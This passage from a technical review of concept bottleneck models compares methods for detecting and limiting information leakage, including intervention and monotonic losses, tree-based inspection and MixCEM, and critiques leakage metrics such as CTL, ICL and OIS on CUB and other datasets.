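| Label accuracy (%) | 73.31 | 47.61 |
| Average concept AUC (%) | 93.65 | 93.90 |

The Hybrid CBM's accuracy also rose as users corrected concepts, which it had not done without the intervention loss. On the complete version of CUB, all the leaky models improved with corrections, though some only slightly.

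He then asked whether the two models use the concepts the same way. Both label predictors are linear, so for each species he compared the five largest weights in one model with the five largest in the other. On average, 4.31 of the five matched. Two independent CBMs trained from different random seeds matched on 4.45, while a Hybrid CBM trained without the intervention loss matched the independent one on only 2.01. He argues that if we call the independent model interpretable, we should say the same of a leaky model that weighs the concepts almost identically.

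The 26-point gap in label accuracy overstates the effect of the incomplete concept set. Marcou and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 84.9% for CUB with 22 concepts. If they used the same 22 concepts, both models are well below that ceiling, so the independent CBM loses accuracy mostly by mispredicting concepts that would have been informative enough, and the free units partly make up for these mistakes. After several corrections, the Hybrid CBM is more accurate than the independent CBM with every concept correct, which is better evidence that it also uses information missing from the concepts.

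The comparison of weights also leaves out the combined effect of the free units. Suppose five named concepts each have a weight of 2, and 500 free units each have a weight of 0.3 and take values around +1 or −1. None of the five largest weights belongs to a free unit. If the free units vary independently, their total still has a standard deviation of about $0.3 \times \sqrt{500} \approx 6.7$, compared with a maximum of 10 from the five concepts. If their contributions all have the same sign, they add up to 150. Counting the largest weights can't distinguish these cases from a model in which the free units hardly matter, but closing the channel and counting how many labels change, as Debot and Marra do, would.

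### What the concepts no longer explain

The Hybrid CBM names the right species on at least 26% of the test images where the independent CBM is wrong, measured as a share of all test images. Users get 22 concept scores and 500 unnamed numbers as an explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such an explanation is partial, but says that any model with an incomplete concept set has this limitation, including one that doesn't leak.

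Explaining why a model chose a label is different from explaining why that label is correct. A hard CBM computes its label from the concept values alone, so those values fully explain the model's choice, even when the label is wrong, but they can't fully explain why a bird belongs to its species. A leaky model is right more often, but its concept values don't fully explain its own choice either. The leaky model suits someone who mainly wants the right species, but it may not suit a clinician deciding whether to trust a particular recommendation, since the decisive evidence could be a marking on the scan that has nothing to do with the patient.

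Espinosa Zarlenga accepts concerns about shortcuts, fairness and privacy as legitimate and doesn't try to rebut them because, he argues, every deep network can learn shortcuts. That is true, but people adopt CBMs partly to find such shortcuts, and a shortcut that runs through 500 unnamed units is as hard to find as one in an ordinary network.

### A correction that makes things worse

In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, showed that the two conditions don't guarantee safe interventions. They define the harm of correcting a set $S$ of concepts as the increase in the average label loss,

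$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the loss after correcting those concepts and $\mathcal{R}_\varnothing$ is the loss before any correction. Their theorem states that both conditions can hold as closely as one likes while this harm is as large as one likes.

The proof uses an example with one named concept $C$ and one unnamed factor $U$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is $Y = C + bU$, with $b > 1$. The model mispredicts the concept with a small probability $p$. Its residual is 1 if the predicted concept differs from $U$ and 0 otherwise, so the label predictor recovers $U$ by comparing the residual with the concept score.

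For example, $C$ could be a high tumour grade, $U$ spread and $Y$ a dose, with $b = 100$. A patient has a high grade and no spread, so the right dose is 1.

1. The model misreads the grade as low, so its concept score is 0. There is no spread either, so the two agree and the residual is 0.
2. The label predictor compares the score with the residual, correctly concludes that the cancer hasn't spread, and outputs a dose of 0. It is off by 1.
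3. A clinician corrects the grade to 1. The residual is still 0, so the two now differ, and the label predictor concludes that the cancer has spread. It outputs 101, which is off by 100.

If the model misreads the grade in 1% of patients, correcting the grade raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 100. Localisation still holds exactly, and sufficiency falls short by only 0.056 of 0.69 nats.

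The harm can grow without limit only because $b$ can. The correction doesn't increase the number of errors in this example, since the model is wrong about the same 1% of patients before and after it. But the example does expose a weakness in the definition. A harmless residual that simply records $U$ meets sufficiency exactly and misses localisation by 0.056 nats, because the misread grade carries slightly less information than the true one. The safe residual and the dangerous one therefore miss the two conditions by the same total amount, even though the intervention loss is about 100 for the dangerous residual and 0 for the safe one. The theorem is thus a stronger objection to the conditions than to the training method.

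### Penalising each harmful step

The training method has its own problem, because users rarely correct everything. With hundreds of concepts, a user might check three, and the intervention loss covers only the state in which all of them are correct. Verghese and colleagues call an increase in loss after correcting only some of the concepts partial harm, and add a monotonic loss to prevent it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big)\Big]$$

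Here $\ell_S$ is the label loss on one example after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $\ell_{S \cup \{i\}}$ is the loss after also correcting concept $i$. The penalty is zero whenever the extra correction helps or makes no difference. Covering every possible step would take too long, so for each batch they sample five steps, choosing at random how many concepts are already corrected and which ones. The penalty can adjust the residual and the label predictor but not the concept scores, because otherwise the model could lower the penalty by making worse concept predictions.

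They first trained 10,500 small Hybrid CBMs on synthetic data with five named concepts and between 2 and 15 unnamed ones, and tested every order of correction. Without the intervention loss or the monotonic loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. Full correction did more harm the more the label depended on unnamed concepts. The intervention loss made full correction beneficial on average, but partial correction could still do harm. Adding the monotonic loss cut the largest harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%.

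The CUB experiments covered 240 Hybrid CBMs, three for each of 80 different sets of 50 concepts drawn from the 312 original annotations. All the models used image features from a frozen CLIP model and were tested with the same 512 random orders of correcting concepts.

| Measure on CUB | Neither loss | Intervention loss | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest partial harm (nats) | – | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
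| Orders with a harmful state (%) | – | 91.2 | 51.4 |
| Label accuracy (%) | 77.94 | 78.21 | 78.11 |
| Mean squared concept error | 0.1410 | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

The intervention loss also changed the harm of correcting all 50 concepts from 0.0198 to −0.0019 nats, so full correction now helped slightly.

These effects are small. A loss increase of 0.0054 nats corresponds to lowering the probability of the right species from 60% to about 59.7%. An order counts as harmful if any state along it raises the average loss by more than $10^{-8}$, so 91% of orders can be harmful while the harm is barely noticeable. These are averages over the whole test set, so a correction may still do much more damage on a particular photograph.

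The gain from correcting concepts is also tiny, which matters more. In the models trained with the intervention loss, the concept scores are typically off by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Correcting all 50 scores should change the label predictor's input a lot, yet it lowers the loss by only 0.0019 nats. The most likely explanation is that these models get most of their evidence from the residual. Zabounidis and colleagues found the same with CUB's original annotations, which are too noisy to identify species well.

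If a model's predictions did not depend on its named concepts at all, no correction would be harmful and the monotonic loss would be exactly zero. Low harm is therefore a good result only if corrections also help, so an evaluation has to report both.

Training with the intervention loss also raised the concept error, from 0.1410 to 0.1558. This may be because the label predictor puts more weight on the named scores, so the ordinary label loss has a stronger effect on them. That would mean new leakage into the named scores, but Verghese and colleagues didn't compute a leakage score that could confirm it.

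### Confining leakage to the leaves of a tree

In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) also allow leakage, but only where the named concepts are not enough to predict the label, and they mark where it happens. Their label predictor is a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the concepts until it reaches a leaf with a label. They build it in three steps.

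1. Train the concept predictor and, separately, a tree on the true binary concepts. This tree can't contain leakage.
2. At each leaf, try to grow a smaller tree from the training images that end up there. For the concepts already used on the way to the leaf, the new tree receives the concept predictor's probabilities, which they first calibrate to match observed frequencies. For all other concepts, it receives the true binary values.
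3. Attach the smaller trees that improve the separation of the classes and leave the other leaves as they were.

All images at a leaf have the same binary values for the concepts on its path. If the probability of one of those concepts still separates the classes, it must contain information that the binary value lacks. The method estimates this leakage by the split's information gain, which is the drop in label entropy. A user can therefore see which decisions use leaked information and how much, and can fall back on the original tree.

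On CUB, for example, the original tree couldn't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The smaller tree separated them by checking whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was above 70%. Ragkousis and Parbhoo found a plausible reason in photographs, where red-headed woodpeckers have a plain white breast and red-bellied ones often show orange spots. In this case the "leak" may be legitimate evidence about the breast that the yes-or-no annotation left out.

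| Label accuracy (%) | Digits with shape concepts | CUB, 45 concepts | Intensive-care survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree on hard concepts | 47.20 | 46.51 | 81.65 |
| Extended tree, separately trained concepts | 49.62 | 47.39 | 82.05 |
| Tree on soft concepts | 48.42 | 55.59 | 83.05 |
| Extended tree, jointly trained concepts ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 83.16 | 56.55 | 82.55 |
| Network without concepts | 99.99 | 84.35 | 92.74 |

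With separately trained concepts, controlling leakage this way improves accuracy only slightly. On CUB, the extended tree is less than one point more accurate than the hard tree and eight points less accurate than a tree that uses soft concepts throughout. Not all of that eight-point gap is due to leakage. If a hard tree gets one concept wrong near the root, it sends the image down the wrong path and cannot recover, while probabilities can reduce the effect of such mistakes.

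Joint training raises label accuracy much more, but it makes the concept probabilities less meaningful. On the digits, concept accuracy fell from 89.9% to 83.4% as label accuracy rose to 83%. In a smaller test with three digits, splitting one leaf raised its accuracy from 45% to 58% with separately trained concepts (an information gain of 0.23 bits) and to 81% with jointly trained concepts (0.97 bits). Information gain therefore correctly identifies the jointly trained split as leakier.

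The estimates are less reliable on CUB, where Ragkousis and Parbhoo allowed leaves with a single training image. Because the probabilities differ slightly between photographs, a tree with such small leaves can separate almost any training images by chance, so part of the measured gain is probably memorisation.

They report no test of interventions, and the woodpecker example suggests why one is needed. The two species share a leaf, so they must have the same recorded value for the breast pattern. If a user sets the concept to that value, the probability becomes 0 or 1 for both species, and the tree gives them the same label, which is wrong for one of them. Similarly, in the example of Havasi and colleagues, confirming that a dog has fur changed the prediction to cat. With the tree, the user can at least see which split caused the error.

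### Leakage that spoils under a distribution shift

Leaked information can also become harmful when the input is unlike the training data. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studies interventions on images of this kind, such as photographs with random black and white pixels. An expert may still be able to identify the concepts in these images, so interventions should be especially useful.

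"Avoiding Leakage Poisoning" found that corrections helped a concept embedding model (CEM) much less on noisy photographs than on clean ones. Even with every concept correct, its accuracy was far lower on the noisy photographs. A CEM computes two vectors from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction only selects between them. Both vectors still contain the noise's effects on the network's features, a problem the paper calls leakage poisoning. An ordinary soft CBM doesn't have this problem, because each correction replaces a score with a fixed number and so removes the noise in that score.

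Their remedy, the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM), gives each concept a pair of fixed vectors, $\bar c_i^{+}$ and $\bar c_i^{-}$, which are the same for every image. It adds a residual $r_i(x)$ computed from the image, scaled by how certain the model is about the concept:

$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar c_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x)$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability of the concept and $H$ is its entropy in bits. At a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 and the residual disappears. About 53% of the residual passes at 0.9, and about 92% passes at 0.99. The model then mixes the two vectors in proportion to $\hat p_i$, and a correction sets that proportion to 0 or 1. The design relies on the observation that concept predictions were much less certain on noisy images than on clean ones.

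Training adds a prior loss to the usual label and concept losses. The prior loss is the label loss when the model uses only the fixed vectors, chosen according to the true concepts. It resembles the intervention loss but closes the residual, which the intervention loss leaves open, so the label predictor has to learn to predict the label from the concepts alone. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also use random interventions and switch off randomly chosen residuals during training. At test time, they average the predictions from 50 versions of the model with different residuals switched off.

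On clean images, MixCEM is about as accurate as other leaky models. It scored 74.5% on CUB with 22 concepts, against 74.4% for a CEM and 56.5% for a joint soft CBM. On AwA2 with 9 concepts, it scored 88.7%, against 90.1% for the CEM and 76.3% for the CBM. Marcou and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 76.2% without leakage in that AwA2 setting, so MixCEM clearly leaks.

MixCEM's gains appear on noisy images. With 5% of the pixels corrupted on the incomplete CUB, MixCEM reached 29.7% accuracy before any correction and the CEM reached 24.1%. After corrections on the incomplete AwA2, MixCEM improved on the CEM by up to about 48%. Blurred, downsampled and distorted images gave similar results.

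Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for any intervention, called bounded intervenability. After a user corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that knows only those concepts, whatever has happened to the image. They approximated that classifier and found that, among the models that can compensate for missing concepts, only MixCEM usually met the standard. It fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA, where they suspect noisy concept labels. They excluded GlanceNets from the comparison because users cannot correct a GlanceNet that rejects an image.

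Another test used TravelingBirds, a version of CUB that pairs each species with a kind of background during training and changes the pairing at test time. With an incomplete concept set and every concept corrected, MixCEM beat IntCEM, the CEM trained with simulated interventions, by more than 10 points. With the complete set and no corrections, a Probabilistic CBM outperformed MixCEM. The researchers suggest that fixed vectors help by blocking information unrelated to the concepts, including the background in this dataset.

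On familiar images, the gate doesn't protect someone reading the concepts from leakage. A clear photograph gives confident concept predictions, which let most of the residual through. If the model is 99% sure that a dog has fur, the vector for "fur" can contain almost all the extra information the residual holds about the dog. The scores a user would trust most are therefore the ones whose vectors have the most room for unnamed information. The gate also depends on the concept predictor becoming unsure when the input changes, so a shift that leaves the predictor confident but wrong would let the poisoned residual through.

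Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note two further limits of MixCEMs. Corrected MixCEMs don't always regain their full accuracy on shifted images when the concept set is incomplete. And if an image is so degraded that even the expert can't identify a concept, nobody can correct that concept, and MixCEM may not fully block the poisoning.

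## Comparing the methods on the same measures

Researchers who propose a way to block leakage usually also choose the test for it. For each method, the table lists what they measured and what they could have missed.

| Method | What its authors measured | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard and autoregressive CBMs, Havasi and colleagues | Accuracy, interventions | Leakage where the true concepts already determine the label |
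| Binary latent side channel, Havasi and colleagues | Accuracy with and without the channel, completeness, interventions | Latents that copy named concepts |
| Stochastic CBM, Vandenhirtz and colleagues | Accuracy, calibration, interventions | Label information that survives averaging |
| Averaged dropout votes, Lockhart and colleagues | Accuracy on toy data and digits | Graded votes close to a concept's boundary |
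| VLG-CBM, Srivastava and colleagues | Accuracy at five concepts per class | Several classes encoded in one score |
| SupCBM, Sun and colleagues | Accuracy after removing concepts | Class cues in the scores of a class's own concepts |
| Concept whitening, Chen and colleagues | Accuracy, similarity between features | Patterns within one axis's map |
| Orthogonal loss, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou | Accuracy after rounding | Information in the 0s and 1s |
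| Separated residuals, Zabounidis and colleagues | Accuracy with wrong concepts or residuals | Leakage in the named scores |
| Penalised side channel, Debot and Marra | Share of labels that survive closing the channel, interventions | Leakage in the named scores |
| GlanceNets | Alignment, leakage on unfamiliar images | Leakage on images the model accepts |
| Minimal CBMs, Almudévar and colleagues | Nuisance information, accuracy | Label information in the encoder's mean |
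| Information-bottleneck losses, Galliamov and colleagues | OIS, NIS, accuracy, interventions | Label information unrelated to other concepts |
| f-CBM, Moreau and colleagues | CTL, accuracy, interventions | Label information spread thinly over many scores |
| Intervention loss, Espinosa Zarlenga | Accuracy, interventions, largest weights | Reliance on many small unnamed units |
| Monotonic loss, Verghese and colleagues | Harm from partial corrections | A model that ignores its concepts |
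| Extended tree, Ragkousis and Parbhoo | Information gain at each leaf | Errors that corrections cause |
| MixCEM, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | Accuracy after corrections on noisy images | Unnamed information in the vectors for clear images |

Only two of these groups computed a leakage score that other researchers had proposed, and they chose different ones. OIS and NIS relate the concepts to each other, while CTL relates each concept to the label. Even ICL scores aren't always comparable, because Parisini and colleagues scale the predicted pair by the predicted entropies and the true pair by the true entropies, whereas Moreau and colleagues divide both by the predicted entropies. Suppose the mutual information within each pair is 0.30 nats, and each predicted concept has an entropy of 0.60 nats and each true one 0.69. ICL is then 0.065 by Parisini and colleagues' original formula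 and 0 by Moreau and colleagues' version.

Other papers have applied such measures to their own models. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as how far a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor using the true concepts. Any model below that ceiling therefore scores zero, as a concept embedding model (CEM) with 64.8% accuracy would on CUB with 22 concepts, where the estimated ceiling was 84.9%. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes ten CBMs trained to differ in their concept predictions, and uses CTL and ICL on AwA2 to check whether this variety increased leakage. It reports no increase, but this check can't rank blocking methods.

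### What raises CTL and ICL

Parisini and colleagues (Journal of Machine Learning Research, 2026) provide the broadest comparison under one pair of scores. They trained soft and logit CBMs jointly at many values of $\lambda$, the weight of the concept loss, and hard CBMs independently. They compared the scores with what happens when users correct every concept. Their intervention score is the accuracy of a label predictor trained separately on the true concepts, minus the accuracy of the model's own label predictor on the same concepts. It is zero if the model uses true concepts as well as it could.

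Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. Two soft CBMs on 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated scenes, predicted every concept and label correctly, one with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the other with $\lambda = 0.01$. When all the concepts were set to their true values, the first model lost no accuracy, but the second fell 67 points below the reference. CTL and ICL distinguished the two models, while OIS varied too much between repeated evaluations to do so.

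The next table shows the correlation between each leakage score and the intervention score across soft and logit CBMs. TabularToy is a version of Mahinpei and colleagues' two-out-of-three task, and HAM10K contains images of skin lesions.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
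| dSprites, uncorrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, uncorrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL correlates more strongly with the intervention score than OIS does on all eight datasets, and its correlation is statistically significant on each. Parisini and colleagues say that both of their scores, CTL and ICL, systematically outperform OIS, but ICL is slightly behind it on three of the eight. CTL accounts for about 70% of the variation in the intervention score on 3dshapes with uncorrelated concepts, but only about a quarter on HAM10K. The models being compared differ only in $\lambda$ and in whether they pass on probabilities or logits, so the correlations show that CTL tracks leakage as those two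 settings change, but not that it could rank a Stochastic CBM against a GlanceNet.

Four choices raised the scores:

- **Weak concept supervision.** Leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose, but it levelled off above zero. From about $\lambda = 10$, some models learned the label poorly and others leaked more again.
- **An encoding richer than the annotations.** With binary concepts, logits leaked more than probabilities, and raising $\lambda$ helped them less.
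- **Missing concepts.** Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. On CUB with 22 concepts, a label predictor on the true values reached 83.6%, close to the ceiling that Marcou and colleagues estimated.
- **A label predictor of the wrong form.** A linear predictor on a nonlinear task increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons, and strong concept supervision usually didn't make up for it.

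Hard CBMs had CTL and ICL close to zero on every dataset. Parisini and colleagues treat this as a check on the scores, because they consider hard CBMs free of leakage by construction. The check is limited because rounding mistakes usually make a single concept less informative about the label, and CTL counts a deficit as zero. The mistakes in many concepts together could still identify a class.

OIS and NIS failed the same check, as both were well above zero for hard CBMs. NIS even tended to be higher for models that responded better to corrections. Galliamov and colleagues rely on these two scores for the leakage results of their information-bottleneck losses. In their CUB experiments, OIS was 3.8% for the hard independent CBM and 4.7% for the soft joint CBM. If the hard model doesn't leak, most of the soft model's score isn't leakage either, so a fall to 2.0% is hard to interpret.

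Parisini and colleagues recommend that, before building a CBM, designers train several classifiers on the true concepts, from a linear one to more flexible ones. If none is accurate enough, the concept set is incomplete, and they conclude that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model unless more annotations are available. If only the flexible ones are accurate, a linear label predictor will probably cause leakage. The encoding should then be no richer than the annotations, and CTL and ICL can help to choose $\lambda$. A designer who adds an unnamed channel has to check that the model doesn't rely on it too much, which neither score measures.

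### Leakage built to order

Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure, $I(y;\hat c \mid c)$, on data where they controlled the amount of leakage. There was no trained concept predictor in the main experiments. They constructed the "predicted" concepts directly:

1. They drew a vector of $d$ random features for each data point.
2. The first $b$ features determined the true binary concepts through a random projection.
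3. Each predicted concept combined the same projection with a second one, which mixed in the remaining $d - b$ features. This second part was the leak.
4. A small random network computed the probabilities of five labels from the true concepts and the leak.

Raising $b$ leaves fewer features for the leak, so the estimate should fall. The experiments covered 30 values of $b$, with 500 to 10,000 data points, 500 or 2,500 features, 50 or 200 concepts and two noise levels. Each result was averaged over five runs. The estimate fell in nearly all settings, most steadily with many features and little noise.

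The measure of leakage is the gap between the log losses of two classifiers, one trained on the true concepts alone and one on the true and predicted concepts together. The choice of classifier made a large difference to the estimates. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. A small neural network did reasonably well with little noise, while random forests often gave negative estimates and barely responded to the amount of leakage.

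The arithmetic explains why. If $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_{c\hat c}$ are the amounts by which the two classifiers' losses exceed the lowest achievable ones, the estimate is

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) + \epsilon_c - \epsilon_{c\hat c}.$$

Leakage looks too high if the classifier trained on the true concepts alone is weak, and too low or even negative if the one trained on both the true and predicted concepts is weak. The second classifier has twice as many inputs. With 200 concepts and 500 data points, it had 400 inputs and only 350 training examples.

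These experiments test only whether the estimate moves in the right direction, because Makonnen and colleagues did not compare its size with a known true value. Most of the constructed leaks are also much larger than those in real CBMs. If the 2,500 features are independent and have equal variance, a predicted concept agrees with its true value only about 55% of the time at the smallest $b$ and 75% halfway through the range. Agreement reaches 95%, the typical concept accuracy on CUB, only at the very end of the range.

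In a preliminary experiment closer to practice, Makonnen and colleagues trained joint soft CBMs on 10,000 synthetic data points. The leakage estimate fell as $\lambda$ rose for every number of concepts, which agrees with the CTL and ICL results. The estimates were lower than for the constructed leaks, as expected for models that also have to predict their concepts. The researchers say the study's main limitation is its reliance on synthetic data, and they tested no method designed to stop leakage.

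### An energy-based model with almost no measured leakage

*Measuring What Matters* compares four architectures on pictures of fictional robots. The task is to tell two types of robot apart by body parts such as a round head or pointed feet, and a known rule links the parts to the type. The "discovered" concept set is flawed in a realistic way. It has a separate concept for each of the six kinds of foot in the training data instead of one concept for pointed feet. In the test data, 40% of the robots have a kind of foot that never occurred in training, so all six foot concepts are false for them.

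The table gives each model's CTL and ICL from a single training run, along with average results over several runs. The last two columns cover only the robots whose predicted type was most likely to change with a correction. An ordinary network reached 88% on this task.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Label right, no corrections (%) | Change with the model's own answers (points) | Change with true concepts (points) |
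|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 77.6 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | 85.8 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | 86.1 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | 74.0 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

By CTL and ICL, the energy-based CBM leaks the least of the four by a wide margin. But until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the type from an encoding of the image. Its concept scores carry little extra information about the label because the label predictor doesn't need them to. An ordinary image classifier with a perfect concept detector attached would also score zero on both measures, although its concepts would explain none of its predictions.

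The column for the model's own answers shows this. In that test, the researchers "corrected" concepts by inserting the model's own predictions, rounded to 0 or 1. No concept changed its value, so a model that relied only on those values would have given the same answer as before. Any correction makes the energy-based CBM predict from the concepts instead of the image, and its accuracy on the affected robots fell by 6 points.

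The effect was much larger when CLIP had labelled the concepts. The energy-based model's overall accuracy fell from 83.8% to 66.2% after at most one correction per robot. On the affected robots, it fell by 44.5 points when the model's own concept predictions were inserted and by 43.2 when the true concepts were. The inserted values therefore hardly mattered, and the loss came from cutting off the image. In a separate test on the discovered concepts, removing the concept terms from the training loss made this model about 8 points more accurate at naming the type, confirming that it can do the task without them.

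The plain CBM, by contrast, has a CTL about 30 times that of the energy-based model, yet replacing its scores with rounded ones changed nothing. Its label predictor had learned from true concept values, so it apparently did not use the extra information in the scores. That information probably comes from the unfamiliar feet, as it came from unfamiliar digits in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment. CTL therefore measures the information in the scores, and it can be too high or too low as a measure of what the model uses.

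For the energy-based model, one could replace $\hat c$ with the image encoding in the measure of Makonnen and colleagues, so that it covers everything the label predictor receives. This would reveal the missing foot information. The measure would still be zero on a dataset where the true concepts determine the label, even for a model that ignored its concepts completely. Tests of reliance, such as closing a side channel or inserting the model's own answers, don't have that limitation.

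### Cleaner scores and fuller vectors

Leakage can move in the same way within the concept layer of a CEM, because the model predicts a probability for each concept but passes vectors to the label predictor. As Parisini and colleagues raised the concept weight and the rate of simulated interventions during training, CTL and ICL fell when computed from the probabilities, as in an ordinary CBM. But each concept's vector carried more and more information about the other concepts, so measuring only the probabilities would have wrongly suggested that leakage was disappearing.

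Saralajew and colleagues found the same gap on CUB by a different method. They tried to reconstruct CEM predictions from the exposed concept scores alone and could not, because the missing information about the species was in the vectors. This may explain why removing up to 90% of CUB's concepts barely affects a CEM's accuracy, as Parisini and colleagues note.

Interventions don't reliably expose the leak either, because a CEM can leak heavily and still have a perfect intervention score. During training, a simulated correction gives the label predictor the vector that matches the true concept value. The model can therefore improve by storing more information about the label in matching vectors than in the others, so that a correction selects the more informative vector. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it on TabularToy and CUB but not on their other three datasets.

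A vector can contain information that the model can't use. In *Measuring What Matters*, a classifier trained on the CEM's vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet identified with at least 99% accuracy whether the feet were pointed. The same kind of classifier trained on familiar feet was between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the run. The CEM's label predictor, which had also learned only from familiar feet, made little use of the information about whether unfamiliar feet were pointed. A high leakage score for these vectors would be correct but would overstate the effect on the robot's predicted type.

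### Estimator noise

The CTL values of the cleanest models are close to the size of the estimation error. CTL sets negative differences to zero before averaging, so random errors don't cancel. A model with no leakage would have an average CTL of about 0.004 if the error in each concept's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.01. The energy-based CBM's 0.002 and the 0.003 to 0.005 that Moreau and colleagues report for f-CBM on text and news are similar. These values support the claim that each concept score leaks little, but they don't support ranking these models.

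The error of nearest-neighbour estimates depends on the number of dimensions, so subtracting an estimate for a single binary concept from one for a 16-dimensional vector gives a meaningless result. Parisini and colleagues therefore compare the vectors only across CEMs, without using the true concepts as a baseline. This comparison shows which of two CEMs stores more information about the label, but not how much of that information is leakage.

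The ranking in *Measuring What Matters* also comes from one training run per model. The gap between the energy-based CBM and the rest is too wide to be due to chance, but the difference between the CEM and the Probabilistic CBM may not hold in another run. Label accuracy on the same task varied by several points from run to run.

### What counts as a true concept on CUB

All of these scores compare predictions with "true" concept labels. For CUB, these can be either the usual majority vote for each species or the annotations of individual photographs. *Measuring What Matters* found that 72 of 123 papers on CBMs since 2020 used CUB, so the choice of labels affects much of the evidence.

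CTL can change substantially depending on whether majority-vote or individual annotations are treated as the truth. Suppose half of the 200 species have black wings by majority vote, and a model reproduces the majority vote perfectly. Its score carries 0.69 nats of information about the species, the same as the majority-vote concept, so its CTL is zero. Now suppose the annotations of individual photographs are the truth, and they differ from the majority vote at random in 18% of cases, about the overall rate that Saralajew and colleagues found. The true concept then carries only 0.22 nats about the species. Dividing the excess of 0.47 nats by the label's entropy of 5.30 gives a CTL of 0.089, which is nearly the CEM's level in the robot comparison.

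Saralajew and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict a bird's species from frozen concept scores. It reached 72% accuracy with scores from a standard ResNet-50, which uses the whole bird, and 43% when they restricted each score to a small patch of the image. The individual annotations support roughly 37%, so most of the extra information had come from outside the patch. Training with the label loss raised species accuracy again but lowered concept accuracy. Even the patch-based scores weren't faithful to their concept names, since models trained on majority-vote concepts used the bird's head to predict traits of the body, wings and tail.

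In an experiment with the individual annotations, *Measuring What Matters* compared two CBMs on 25 of the species. One learned from the human annotations, and the other, a Label-free CBM, took its concept values from CLIP.

| Model on 25 CUB species | No corrections (%) | All concepts corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-annotated concepts | 39.6 | 70.6 |
| Label-free CBM | 84.8 | 44.5 |

Before any correction, the Label-free CBM looks more than twice as accurate. Replacing its concept scores with the annotators' values lowers its accuracy by 40 points. Some of this loss may come from noise in the annotations or from CLIP representing a trait differently from how the annotators define it, and the experiment was run only once. But on Derm7pt, a set of skin images with concepts annotated by clinicians, both kinds of model started at 69% to 70% accuracy. Full correction raised the model with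 clinicians' concepts to 83.8% and left the label-free one at 68.8%.

### Methods that nobody else has scored in these comparisons

Between them, Parisini and colleagues, Makonnen and colleagues, and *Measuring What Matters* computed leakage scores for hard, soft and logit CBMs, CEMs, Probabilistic CBMs and energy-based CBMs. Of these, only hard CBMs are in the table of blocking methods, and their results were used to check the scores.

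Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, Marcou and colleagues tested the Stochastic CBM, and Debot and Marra tested several side-channel models. These outside tests were partial, and only the whitening test examined what the concept layer itself contains.

None of these comparisons includes the autoregressive CBM, VLG-CBM, SupCBM, GlanceNets, the orthogonal and separation losses, Minimal CBMs, the information-bottleneck losses, f-CBM, the intervention and monotonic losses, the extended tree or MixCEM. The evidence on leakage for these methods comes from their designers. The code for CTL, ICL and the robot benchmark is public, and training a model on that benchmark takes minutes.
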